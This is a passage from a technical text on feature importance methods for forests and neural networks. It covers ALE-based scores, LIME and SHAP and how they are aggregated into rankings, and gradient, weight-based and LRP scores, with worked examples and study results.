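Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separated errors caused by the model from errors caused by estimating the curve on limited data. In their simulations, ALE was particularly sensitive to the number of rows. Using training rows instead of held-out rows added almost no bias, so the benefit of having more rows usually outweighed it. Permutation importance, by contrast, is better computed on held-out rows. Heiß and colleagues also found that cross-validation, which averages curves from several fitted models, reduced the variation due to training, especially for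 models that overfit.

### Turning the curve into a number

A flat curve suggests an unimportant feature, so a natural score is the variance of the centred curve over the rows:

$$\text{ALE main score}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \widehat{\text{ALE}}_j(x_{i,j})^2$$

In the house example, this is (50² + 10² + 40²)/3 = 1,400, or about 37,000 euros after taking the square root. A steep stretch of the curve adds little to the importance score if few rows lie beyond it.

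Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, had already built a similar score from partial dependence, using the standard deviation of the curve for numerical features and a quarter of its range for categorical ones. Their score shares the extrapolation problem of partial dependence, which a score based on ALE largely avoids.

Both scores can miss interactions completely. For example, suppose the model is $f = x_1 x_2$, with independent features that average zero. Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the prediction by $x_2$, which averages zero across rows. The ALE and partial dependence curves for $x_1$ are therefore flat, and the same holds for $x_2$. Both features get a score of zero, even though they fully determine the prediction.

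In the ten-row table, where the target is 1 exactly when A and B are equal, this happens to only one feature. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1 in the eight rows where B is 1 and lowers it by 1 in the other two. The average change is 0.6, which gives A a score of 0.09. Changing B from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1 in five rows and lowers it by 1 in the other five, so B scores zero. Permutation importance gives B a score of 0.32, and MDI ranks B first in the tree that splits on A first.

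Correlation changes the ALE result for $x_1 x_2$ again. If both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the partial dependence curve stays flat, but Apley and Zhu show that the ALE curve becomes

$$\text{ALE}_1(x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(x_1^2 - 1)$$

Its variance is $\rho^2/2$, or about 0.4 at a correlation of 0.9. The score therefore depends on which rows are in the table, even when the function stays the same. Apley and Zhu doubt that separate effects mean much when features interact this strongly, and recommend also plotting the joint effects of pairs of features.

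### Scores from unaveraged differences

Squaring the differences before averaging them keeps interactions in the score, because positive and negative differences can't cancel. Borgonovo and colleagues propose two such scores. The first is half the average squared difference between the two edges. It depends heavily on the grid, because doubling the number of intervals roughly halves the differences for a smooth model and so cuts the score to about a quarter.

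Their second score, $\kappa^{\text{ALE}}$, divides each difference by the width of its interval:

$$\kappa^{\text{ALE}}_j = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\text{difference}}{\text{interval width}}\right)^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of feature } j}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

This works well for smooth functions. For $x_1 x_2$ with independent standard normal features, both features score 1. But a tree's predictions change in jumps, and the slope across a jump grows without limit as the interval around it shrinks. If the intervals are equally wide, doubling their number doubles the contribution of a single jump. A forest's $\kappa^{\text{ALE}}$ scores therefore depend on the grid, and a comparison with a network's scores could reflect the grid as much as the models. Cappelli, Castronuovo and colleagues (2024) nonetheless applied the score to forests in *Random Forest and Feature Importance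 Measures...*, alongside permutation importance and SHAP, to study how weather and air pollution relate to daily emergency admissions.

### Path-based scores

Zhu and Apley instead accumulate the individual differences along separate paths. To build each path, they take one row's difference from each interval and add these differences from left to right. The score is the variance of the resulting curves, taken over both the feature's values and the paths.

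In the house example, the three central houses form one path and the three outlying houses form another. The curves below are measured from 90 square metres.

| Path | At 60 m² | At 90 m² | At 140 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central houses | −80 | 0 | 50 |
| Outlying houses | −40 | 0 | 10 |

The variance of these six values is about 1,667, compared with 1,400 for the averaged curve. The extra 267 comes from the interaction, since floor area affects prices more near the centre. Zhu and Apley choose the common reference point, here 90 square metres, to minimise the variance. They prove that this total score is never below the main score, and that the two are equal only if the feature doesn't interact with any other. A large gap therefore indicates a strong interaction.

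They propose two ways to choose the paths. The quantile method joins the smallest differences from all intervals into one path, the second smallest into another, and so on. This is fast, but it exaggerates the importance of features in models with jagged predictions, such as forests. Random variation makes some differences too small and others too large. Sorting puts the small ones in the same paths and the large ones in others, so the errors accumulate.

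The connected method joins rows with similar values of the other features. At each step, it picks the other feature that best separates small differences from large ones, and splits the rows in all intervals at once, using that feature's median within each interval. It repeats this until each group has one row per interval and forms a path. Because the algorithm doesn't sort the differences by size, random errors tend to cancel along a path.

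For $x_1 x_2$ with independent standard normal features, the quantile method gives both features a score of 1, which is half the rise in squared error from shuffling, as in an additive model. But if the features have a correlation of $\rho$, the quantile score falls to $1 - \rho^2/2$, while half the permutation score rises to $1 + \rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, these are about 0.6 and 1.8. Extrapolation error can't explain the difference, because the model is exactly right everywhere. Along an ALE path, $x_2$ changes with $x_1$, as it does in the data, while shuffling changes $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged.

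### Should scores add up to the variance?

The two scores of 1 add up to twice the variance of $x_1 x_2$, so they aren't shares of a total. Zhu and Apley chose this deliberately, because they want the score of a feature with a separate, additive effect to depend only on that effect. They show that this requirement conflicts with making all scores add up to the variance of the predictions.

Suppose a model predicts $X_1 + X_2$, and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation close to −1. The predictions then hardly vary. If the scores had to add up to the variance of the predictions, both would be close to zero, although a unit change in either feature moves the prediction by one unit. Zhu and Apley give each feature a score of 1. They argue that this is more useful if someone may later control the features separately, but accept that the choice could depend on the application. An analyst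 who wants to know where the variation in existing predictions comes from might reasonably prefer scores that add up to the variance.

### Tests on a network and two tree ensembles

Zhu and Apley's main test used the four-feature simulation described earlier, with its three almost equally accurate models. The separate effects of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each have a variance of 4/3, as does the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_4$ has no effect. The first three features should therefore have equal main scores, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ should have higher total scores than $X_3$.

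The table gives the square roots of the scores. A feature's Shapley score is the average of its squared contributions to individual predictions. The software calculated these contributions by mixing feature values from different rows.

| Score | Model | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE total, connected paths | True function | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| | Neural network | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
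| | Boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| | Random forest | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Shapley | True function | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0 |
| | Neural network | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| | Boosted trees | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| | Random forest | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

The connected ALE scores rank $X_1$ and $X_2$ clearly above $X_3$ in all three models. The Shapley scores do so only for the network. They rank $X_3$ second in the boosted trees and first in the forest. Permutation importance also ranks $X_3$ above $X_2$ in the forest. The ALE main scores are consistent too, between 1.14 and 1.22 for the first three features in every model.

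The choice of paths made a large difference for the forest. The quantile method scored $X_3$ at 1.77, far above the true 1.15, and the irrelevant $X_4$ at 0.21. For the network, the two methods agreed almost exactly.

MDI did worst in this test. It gave $X_3$ 62% of the total importance in the boosted trees and 51% in the forest, although $X_3$ has the smallest total effect of the three relevant features. This is probably because $X_2$ and $X_3$ are strongly correlated, so a split on $X_3$ also captures much of the effect of $X_2$. MDI and ALE were computed on the same two models, so the difference between their rankings comes from the measures.

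These results favour ALE, but Zhu and Apley were judging their own method. Their standard for a correct ranking follows from the property they built into their scores. They left out conditional permutation scores because they consider them unsuitable, and they reported one typical dataset instead of an average over many. The two interacting features were also independent of each other, which avoids the case where the path scores themselves depend on correlation. Even so, the true function doesn't favour ALE over permutation or Shapley scores, since all three rank its features in the same order. The errors in those two scores probably came from the tree models' extrapolation.

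ALE scores also varied less from one trained network to another. In the earlier test with 100 networks and two nearly identical features, the standard deviation of the ALE main scores was 10% to 13% of their mean, compared with 27% to 36% for permutation importance and 22% to 40% for the Shapley scores. In the most extreme network, the ALE scores of the two features were 0.20 and 0.38, while the most extreme Shapley scores were 0.69 and 0.005.

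### A network trained on bicycle rentals

Zhu and Apley also computed importance scores for a neural network trained on the Washington bicycle data, this time with ten features and the logarithm of hourly rentals as the target. The table gives the square roots of the scores for five of the features, with each feature's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Feature | ALE main | ALE total, connected paths | Permutation |
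|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 (1) | 1.983 (1) | 1.870 (1) |
| Working day | 0.090 (5) | 0.561 (2) | 0.671 (2) |
| Feels-like temperature | 0.262 (2) | 0.363 (3) | 0.401 (4) |
| Quarter | 0.261 (3) | 0.287 (4) | 0.419 (3) |
| Holiday | 0.025 (10) | 0.268 (5) | 0.287 (6) |

Whether a day is a working day has little average effect on rentals, but it changes their timing. Rentals peak in the morning and evening on working days but not on other days. The main score averages out these opposing changes, while the total score includes them. Across all ten features, the ALE total ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with permutation importance but only 0.69 with the ALE main ranking, even though both ALE scores come from the same calculations. A paper that reports an "ALE importance" therefore has to specify which score it used.

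## How do LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, and can these be added up into a ranking?

LIME explains a single prediction with the coefficients of a local linear model, while SHAP divides the gap between that prediction and the average prediction among the features. Analysts can average either kind of score over many rows to rank the features. But different ways of averaging can give different rankings, and none of these rankings shows whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate.

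### How LIME works on a table

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with examples from text and images. Their Python package includes a version for tables, which works as follows with the default settings in LIME's documentation.

1. Divide each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Generate 5,000 artificial points. For each feature, draw a bin or category at its training frequency, independently of the other features, then draw a numerical value from within the bin.
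3. Compute the model's prediction at every point.
4. Recode each point as ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature that falls in the same bin or category as in the row of interest.
5. Give more weight to points that match the row in more features.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the model's outputs from the ones and zeros, and report its largest coefficients.

The linear model $g$ minimises

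$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model being explained, $x_i$ an artificial point, $z_i$ its recoded version and $\pi_i$ its weight. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of non-zero coefficients, which they choose with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. The package's default is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, on up to ten selected features.

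The weight depends on the number of mismatched features $m_i$ and on a setting called the kernel width, $\nu$:

$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m_i}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

Because of the bins, a LIME coefficient for floor area compares houses in the same size range as this one with houses in the other ranges, rather than giving a price per square metre. The R package iml doesn't use bins, so its coefficients are slopes. "LIME coefficients" in two papers may therefore measure different things.

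Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

### A worked example

The rule from the ten-row table predicts 1 exactly when A and B are equal. To explain its prediction for the row where both are 1, LIME draws samples with A = 1 half of the time and B = 1 80% of the time. A sample that differs from that row in one feature has weight $w$.

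| A | B | Share of draws | Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | $w$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | $w$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | $w^2$ |

A and B are independent in the draws, and they stay independent after weighting because each mismatch multiplies the weight by the same factor. Each coefficient is therefore just the average prediction when the feature matches the row, minus the average when it doesn't. The weighted shares of points with A = 1 and B = 1 are

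$$a = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5w} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2w}$$

When A is 1, the rule predicts 1 wherever B is 1, so the average prediction is $b$. When A is 0, the average is $1 - b$. The coefficient of A is therefore $2b - 1$, and by the same reasoning the coefficient of B is $2a - 1$.

With two columns, the default width is 0.75 × √2 ≈ 1.06, which gives $w = \exp(-1/2.25) \approx 0.641$. Then $b = 0.8/0.928 = 0.862$ and $a = 0.5/0.821 = 0.609$, so the coefficients are 0.72 and 0.22.

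| Kernel width | $w$ | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1.06 (default) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Very narrow | near 0 | near 1 | near 1 |

The narrow kernel gives a local explanation, showing that changing either feature alone would flip this prediction. The wide kernel gives a global one, and its values of 0.6 and 0 are the same average changes that ALE finds for A and B. The default kernel width lies in between, and it isn't obvious what its values of 0.72 and 0.22 measure.

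The last line of the table holds for ordinary least squares. The package adds a ridge penalty, which dominates the fit once the mismatched points have almost no weight. With 5,000 points and a width of 0.2, the penalty shrinks both coefficients to nearly zero.

### How the settings shape the coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients that a simplified version of LIME returns for a linear model. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They conclude that one shouldn't read much into the size of the coefficients.

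Their follow-up covers the package's own sampling and weights, though without the ridge penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of artificial points grows. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero. For a very wide kernel, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\text{average prediction in the row's bin of } j \;-\; \text{average prediction in the other bins of } j$$

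The default kernel is close to this case in tables with many columns. With 20 columns, the weight formula gives $w \approx 0.96$, so each mismatch lowers a point's weight by only about 4%, and LIME explanations are much less local than the name suggests.

The explanations are also coarse. Two houses that fall in the same bins for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model predicts quite different prices for them. Nearly identical houses can get very different explanations if a bin edge falls between them.

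The number of bins affects the coefficients even for a linear model. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the row has a value just above 0. With four bins, the row's bin averages 2.5 and the other three together average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the row's bin averages 0 and so do the other four together, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with ten features, going from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero.

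For non-linear models, the kernel width can even change the sign of a coefficient, as they found with a model of wine data. This also happens in the ten-row table. In the row where A and B are both 0, the rule predicts 1, and changing A to 1 would lower the prediction to 0, so A's value supports the prediction. But at the default width its coefficient is −0.44, because most of the artificial points have B = 1, where A = 0 gives a prediction of 0. The coefficient is positive only at widths below 0.60.

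Two of their findings affect comparisons between forests and networks. First, LIME samples each feature separately, so it ignores correlations and queries the model at unrealistic points, much as shuffling does. Second, LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as trees do. If a forest and a network get different LIME scores, some of the difference may come from how LIME handles each kind of model.

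### Instability between runs

LIME's coefficients change from run to run even when the model and the row stay the same, because each run draws new artificial points. *Green LIME* (2025) names instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME, and most later tests contradict Ribeiro and colleagues' description of it as fairly robust to sampling noise. In the worked example with a very wide kernel, B's coefficient should be 0, but with 5,000 points the estimate would typically be off by about 0.025. Features whose true coefficients differ by less than that can easily swap places. Four times as many points would halve the error.

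Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and explained the same prediction 100 times, each time using 1,000 artificial points and the lasso to pick the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. S-LIME tests whether the next feature's lead is large enough to hold with a new sample of points, and adds points until it is. If two features are equally important, adding points will never determine their order, so the procedure needs an upper limit on the number of points.

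How much explanations change between runs varies a lot between datasets. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports an average overlap between runs of 0.79 for standard LIME on a deep neural network and 0.87 on a support vector machine. Replacing the random points with real rows raised the overlap to 1. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found identical top features in every run for six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, all from the same two datasets.

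Repeatable explanations can still be wrong. The network intrusion study also ran a version of LIME that samples differently, repairing artificial points so they follow the rules of network traffic. With this version, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575 in the six cases that had been perfectly repeatable. Across all 12 cases, the result of a common test of whether the scores match the model's behaviour changed sign in five, including all four deep networks. Similarly, fixing the random seed makes the output reproducible but doesn't remove the sampling error.

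### How SHAP divides a prediction

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in a set $S$ keep their values from the row of interest and the others take values from rows of a background dataset. With $d$ features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

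$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \text{ without } j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The SHAP value of feature $j$ is the change in the average prediction when the row's value for $j$ is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the row's features can be revealed. A row's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, whereas LIME coefficients are not guaranteed to do so.

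The average prediction over the ten background rows is 0.5. For the row where A and B are both 1, knowing only A raises the average to 0.8, knowing only B leaves it at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1.

| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

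SHAP has no kernel width to choose, but the choice of background data plays a similar role. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, stress that a different background defines a different set of true SHAP values, so the choice determines what is being estimated. Filling in the missing features from other rows also creates unrealistic combinations, as shuffling does. Some versions of SHAP instead draw plausible values given the known features, but this can give credit to features that the model doesn't use.

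An exact calculation needs $2^{d-1}$ sets for each feature, or more than half a million with 20 features. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, evaluates a sample of these sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that this is close to LIME. The main differences are that kernel SHAP uses no bins and its weights are set so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

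TreeSHAP follows all the feature subsets down each tree at once, which makes an exact calculation fast, and then adds up the results over the ensemble. One variant uses a background dataset, while another uses the number of training rows in each tree node and so can give different values for two trees that compute the same function. A study that applies TreeSHAP to a forest and kernel SHAP to a network may therefore be using slightly different measures for the two models, even though it reports both as SHAP.

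Kernel SHAP also varies between runs. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a transformer network refused a loan with high confidence. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another run on the same network and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They drew 100 new background rows for each run, a number common in the official SHAP tutorials. On larger datasets, redrawing these rows generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model, but on smaller datasets it generally caused less. Summarising the background data by clustering made the runs more alike, but could move the scores far from those based on the full training data.

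Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, found SHAP more stable than LIME. They took 50 rows from each of four datasets, explained each row 50 times, and counted how many top positions had a reliable order. For a random forest, SHAP had at least as many reliably ordered positions as LIME for every row in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of rows in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP's scores hardly changed between runs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hwang and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things. Conti and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same background data, and apparently didn't redraw it for each run. They didn't test neural networks.

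### From single rows to a ranking

A feature's usual global score is the mean absolute value of its scores over the rows. The following table shows these means for the ten-row example, with the default kernel width for LIME.

| Row (A, B) | Number of rows | LIME, A | LIME, B | SHAP, A | SHAP, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | −0.72 | −0.22 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
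| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.44 | −0.22 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Both methods rank A first overall, although SHAP gives B the larger score in the last two rows. SHAP's averages of 0.34 and 0.16 exactly equal the Gini importances from the forest with $K = 1$, because in this table both calculations average a feature's contribution over the two possible orders. The match is specific to this simple case and doesn't hold for forests with other settings.

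Instead of the mean absolute value, Ribeiro and colleagues use the square root of each feature's summed absolute coefficients, as a step in choosing a few varied rows to show a user. This gives the same ranking, because taking the square root doesn't change the order. Another option is to count the rows where a feature is among the top few in the explanation.

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLIME*, proposed a score that gives more weight to explanations dominated by the feature. If $w_{ij}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in row $i$, and $n_j$ the number of rows in which it isn't zero, then

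$$\text{NormLIME}(j) = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i:\, w_{ij} \neq 0} |w_{ij}| \cdot \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}$$

Suppose that LIME gives the following coefficients for four houses, in thousands of euros.

| | Floor area | Distance from centre | Garden size |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| House 2 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| House 3 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| House 4 | 30 | −20 | 70 |
| **Mean absolute value** | 30 | 20 | 17.5 |
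| **Times in the top two** | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **NormLIME** | 15.4 | 6.8 | 40.8 |
| **Mean with signs** | 30 | 0 | 17.5 |

Garden size ranks last by mean absolute value and first by NormLIME, which averages only over the rows where a feature appears. NormLIME helps find features that are rare but decisive. It is a poor match for MDI or permutation importance, which both give a low score to a feature that affects few rows.

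The evidence for NormLIME comes mostly from images. In a survey by Ahern and colleagues, 83 people chose which of four pictures best highlighted the distinctive pixels of a handwritten digit. NormLIME got 939 votes, and the three other methods together got 721. The survey shows that people found NormLIME's pictures convincing, but not that its scores rank the columns of a table correctly.

### What the average leaves out

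Taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect. Distance from the centre raises the price of two houses and lowers the price of the other two, but its score would still be 20 if it raised all four. If the signs are kept, opposite effects cancel, as in an ALE curve. In the ten-row table, the signed averages of A and B are exactly zero for both LIME and SHAP.

Taking absolute values also stops sampling noise from cancelling out when averaging across rows. In the wide-kernel example, B's true coefficient is 0 in every row, but the noise in each run would give it a mean absolute value of about 0.02. Drawing more artificial points for each row would reduce this value, but explaining more rows wouldn't.

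A single overall score also hides differences between groups. A score of 17.5 for garden size could mean a moderate effect on every house or a large effect on one in four. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) compared LIME explanations across data points and found that they varied enough to cast doubt on their use as a global explanation. Ahern and colleagues partly address this by computing a separate NormLIME score for each predicted class. An analyst can also compute any of these scores separately for the groups that matter, such as flats and detached houses.

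For comparisons with permutation importance, the most important thing LIME and SHAP leave out is the model's error. They use only predictions, so they can't distinguish a feature that improves those predictions from one that makes them worse. Suppose the target is $X_1$ plus noise, but an overfitted model predicts $X_1 + X_2$, where $X_2$ is irrelevant. The two features are independent and standard normal.

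| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance (squared error, new rows) | 2 | 0 |

The model's output depends equally on both features, as SHAP indicates, but only $X_1$ improves the predictions, which is what permutation importance measures. Shapley values can divide up the reduction in the model's loss instead of its prediction, which would give $X_2$ a negative score here. That calculation needs the true target values, which LIME and ordinary SHAP don't use.

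## Does a neural network have an importance score of its own?

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone who has trained a network also has its weights and can compute its gradients. Researchers have tried to derive importance scores from both, and one recent method converts the network into a decision tree. The tree reproduces the network's outputs exactly, but researchers still have to choose which importance score to calculate from it.

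### Why training leaves no tally

Unlike a split in a tree, which uses one feature, a step of gradient descent moves all of a network's weights at once. One can still divide the resulting change in loss, but only among the weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, multiply each weight's movement by the slope of the training loss $L$ with respect to that weight:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\big(\theta_{i,t+1} - \theta_{i,t}\big)$$

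In the image networks studied, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped lower the loss in an average training step, and most weights alternated between lowering and raising it.

An analyst could add up these amounts for the first-layer weights attached to each feature. This would identify some useless inputs, since weights attached to pixels that are always blank never affect the loss. But weights in later layers act on mixtures of features, so their share of the change doesn't belong to any one feature.

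### Connection weights

The oldest scores use the finished weights. R Documentation's *olden {NeuralNetTools}* lists the original papers for two of them, by Garson (1991) and by Olden and Jackson (2002). For a network with one hidden layer, let $w_{jh}$ be the weight from feature $j$ to hidden unit $h$, and $v_h$ the weight from that unit to the output. The scores are

$$\text{Garson}(j) \propto \sum_h \frac{|w_{jh}|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}|}\,|v_h| \qquad\qquad \text{Olden}(j) = \sum_h w_{jh}\,v_h$$

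Garson's score ignores the signs of the network's weights, so it can't show the direction of an effect, while Olden's keeps them. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested such measures on simulated data. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for Olden's score and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's score, which ecologists used most, did worst.

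Garson's score can change even when a network's predictions stay the same. For example, it gives both features 50% in the network ReLU($x_1$) + ReLU($x_2$), where ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the scores become 9% and 91%. Olden's score does not change, because it uses the product of the two weights.

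If the hidden units are linear, Olden's score is exactly the feature's coefficient, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out. With non-linear units, it can miss a feature completely. The following network computes the rule from the ten-row table, where the target is 1 exactly when A and B are equal:

$$f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(A - B) - \text{ReLU}(B - A)$$

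The weight products for A are −1 and +1, which add up to zero, and the same holds for B. Garson's score gives each feature 50%, regardless of the data.

Importance is even harder to infer from weights in deeper networks. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that a unit's outgoing weights don't indicate its importance while the unit is inactive, and which units are inactive changes from one row of data to the next.

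### Input gradients

A gradient takes this into account, because it measures how fast the output changes with a feature at a particular row. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, turn the gradients into a global score by taking their root mean square over the $n$ training rows:

$$\text{score}(j) \propto \sqrt{\frac{g_{1j}^2 + g_{2j}^2 + \dots + g_{nj}^2}{n}}$$

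where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient for feature $j$ at row $i$. The calculation is fast. For a network that predicts credit card defaults from 23 features, the scores for 25,000 rows took half a second, compared with six hours for LIME. Horel and colleagues ranked features by how often LIME selected them, and four of the top five were the same under both methods.

Gradients depend on units. The slope for floor area is about 11 times smaller in square feet than in square metres, so an analyst has to standardise the features first. Even then, features with similar slopes can have effects of different sizes. Horel and colleagues tested their score on a simulated target that included cos($X_1$) + sin($X_2$), with independent standard normal features, and found the two features about equally important. The exact root-mean-square slopes are 0.66 and 0.75. But the variances of the two terms are 0.20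 and 0.43, so permutation importance would be more than twice as high for $X_2$.

The best-known weakness of using the gradient as an importance score is saturation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) illustrate it in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* with the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, although the output is 1 only because $x$ is large.

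Saturation can affect every row if the features are binary. With $s = A + B$, this network also follows the ten-row rule:

$$f = 1 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - 0.25) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - 0.75) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - 1.25) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - 1.75)$$

The network's output is flat around $s$ = 0, 1 and 2, the only values that occur, so both features get a gradient score of zero. The slope at 0 can be very different from the difference between the predictions at 0 and 1, although Horel and colleagues consider gradients well suited to categorical features because a network treats those features as numbers.

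### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. It starts with the prediction and works backwards, and at each layer it splits a unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the value of $\epsilon$ is somewhat arbitrary and matters most when $z_j$ is small.

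For ReLU networks, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this rule gives the same scores as multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets a score of zero. If a house is 0 km from the centre, its distance scores zero, however much the location adds to its price. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) adds that such scores are a first-order approximation around an input of all zeros, which leaves out interactions between features.

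Harris and Grzes, in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, used another LRP rule, which passes relevance only through positive weights. On a handwritten digit, it gave a much clearer picture than gradients did. But on simulated tables where a single feature determined the class, LRP had difficulty identifying that feature, while gradients identified it perfectly in the table with 30 features and almost as reliably in the two smaller tables. This may be partly because LRP multiplies by the input, which gives values near zero little relevance, and one class consisted of rows where the feature was below 0.5. In another simulation, LRP's rankings improved with more hidden units and with more rows, up to 250,000.

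Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for networks made of linear pieces, no method that gives one number per feature can in general both keep its scores constant within a linear piece and preserve enough information to recover the output. A linear function of $d$ features has $d + 1$ parameters, the slopes and an intercept, so $d$ scores can't describe it fully. They solve this by also giving scores to the network's intercept terms.

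### Rewriting the network as a tree

In a ReLU network, every hidden unit is either on or off for a given row. Rows with the same pattern of active units form a region, and within that region the network is an ordinary linear function. A decision tree can therefore reproduce the network exactly. Each level tests whether one unit is on, which means comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and each leaf contains the linear function for its region. The first network for the ten-row rule becomes this tree:

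| Test | Function in the leaf | Rows (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A − B > 0 | 1 − A + B | (1, 0) |
| B − A > 0 | 1 + A − B | (0, 1) |
| Neither | 1 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

This tree doesn't provide an MDI score, because its splits use combinations of features and weren't chosen to reduce impurity. It is also hard to read for larger networks, since $N$ hidden units allow up to $2^N$ patterns.

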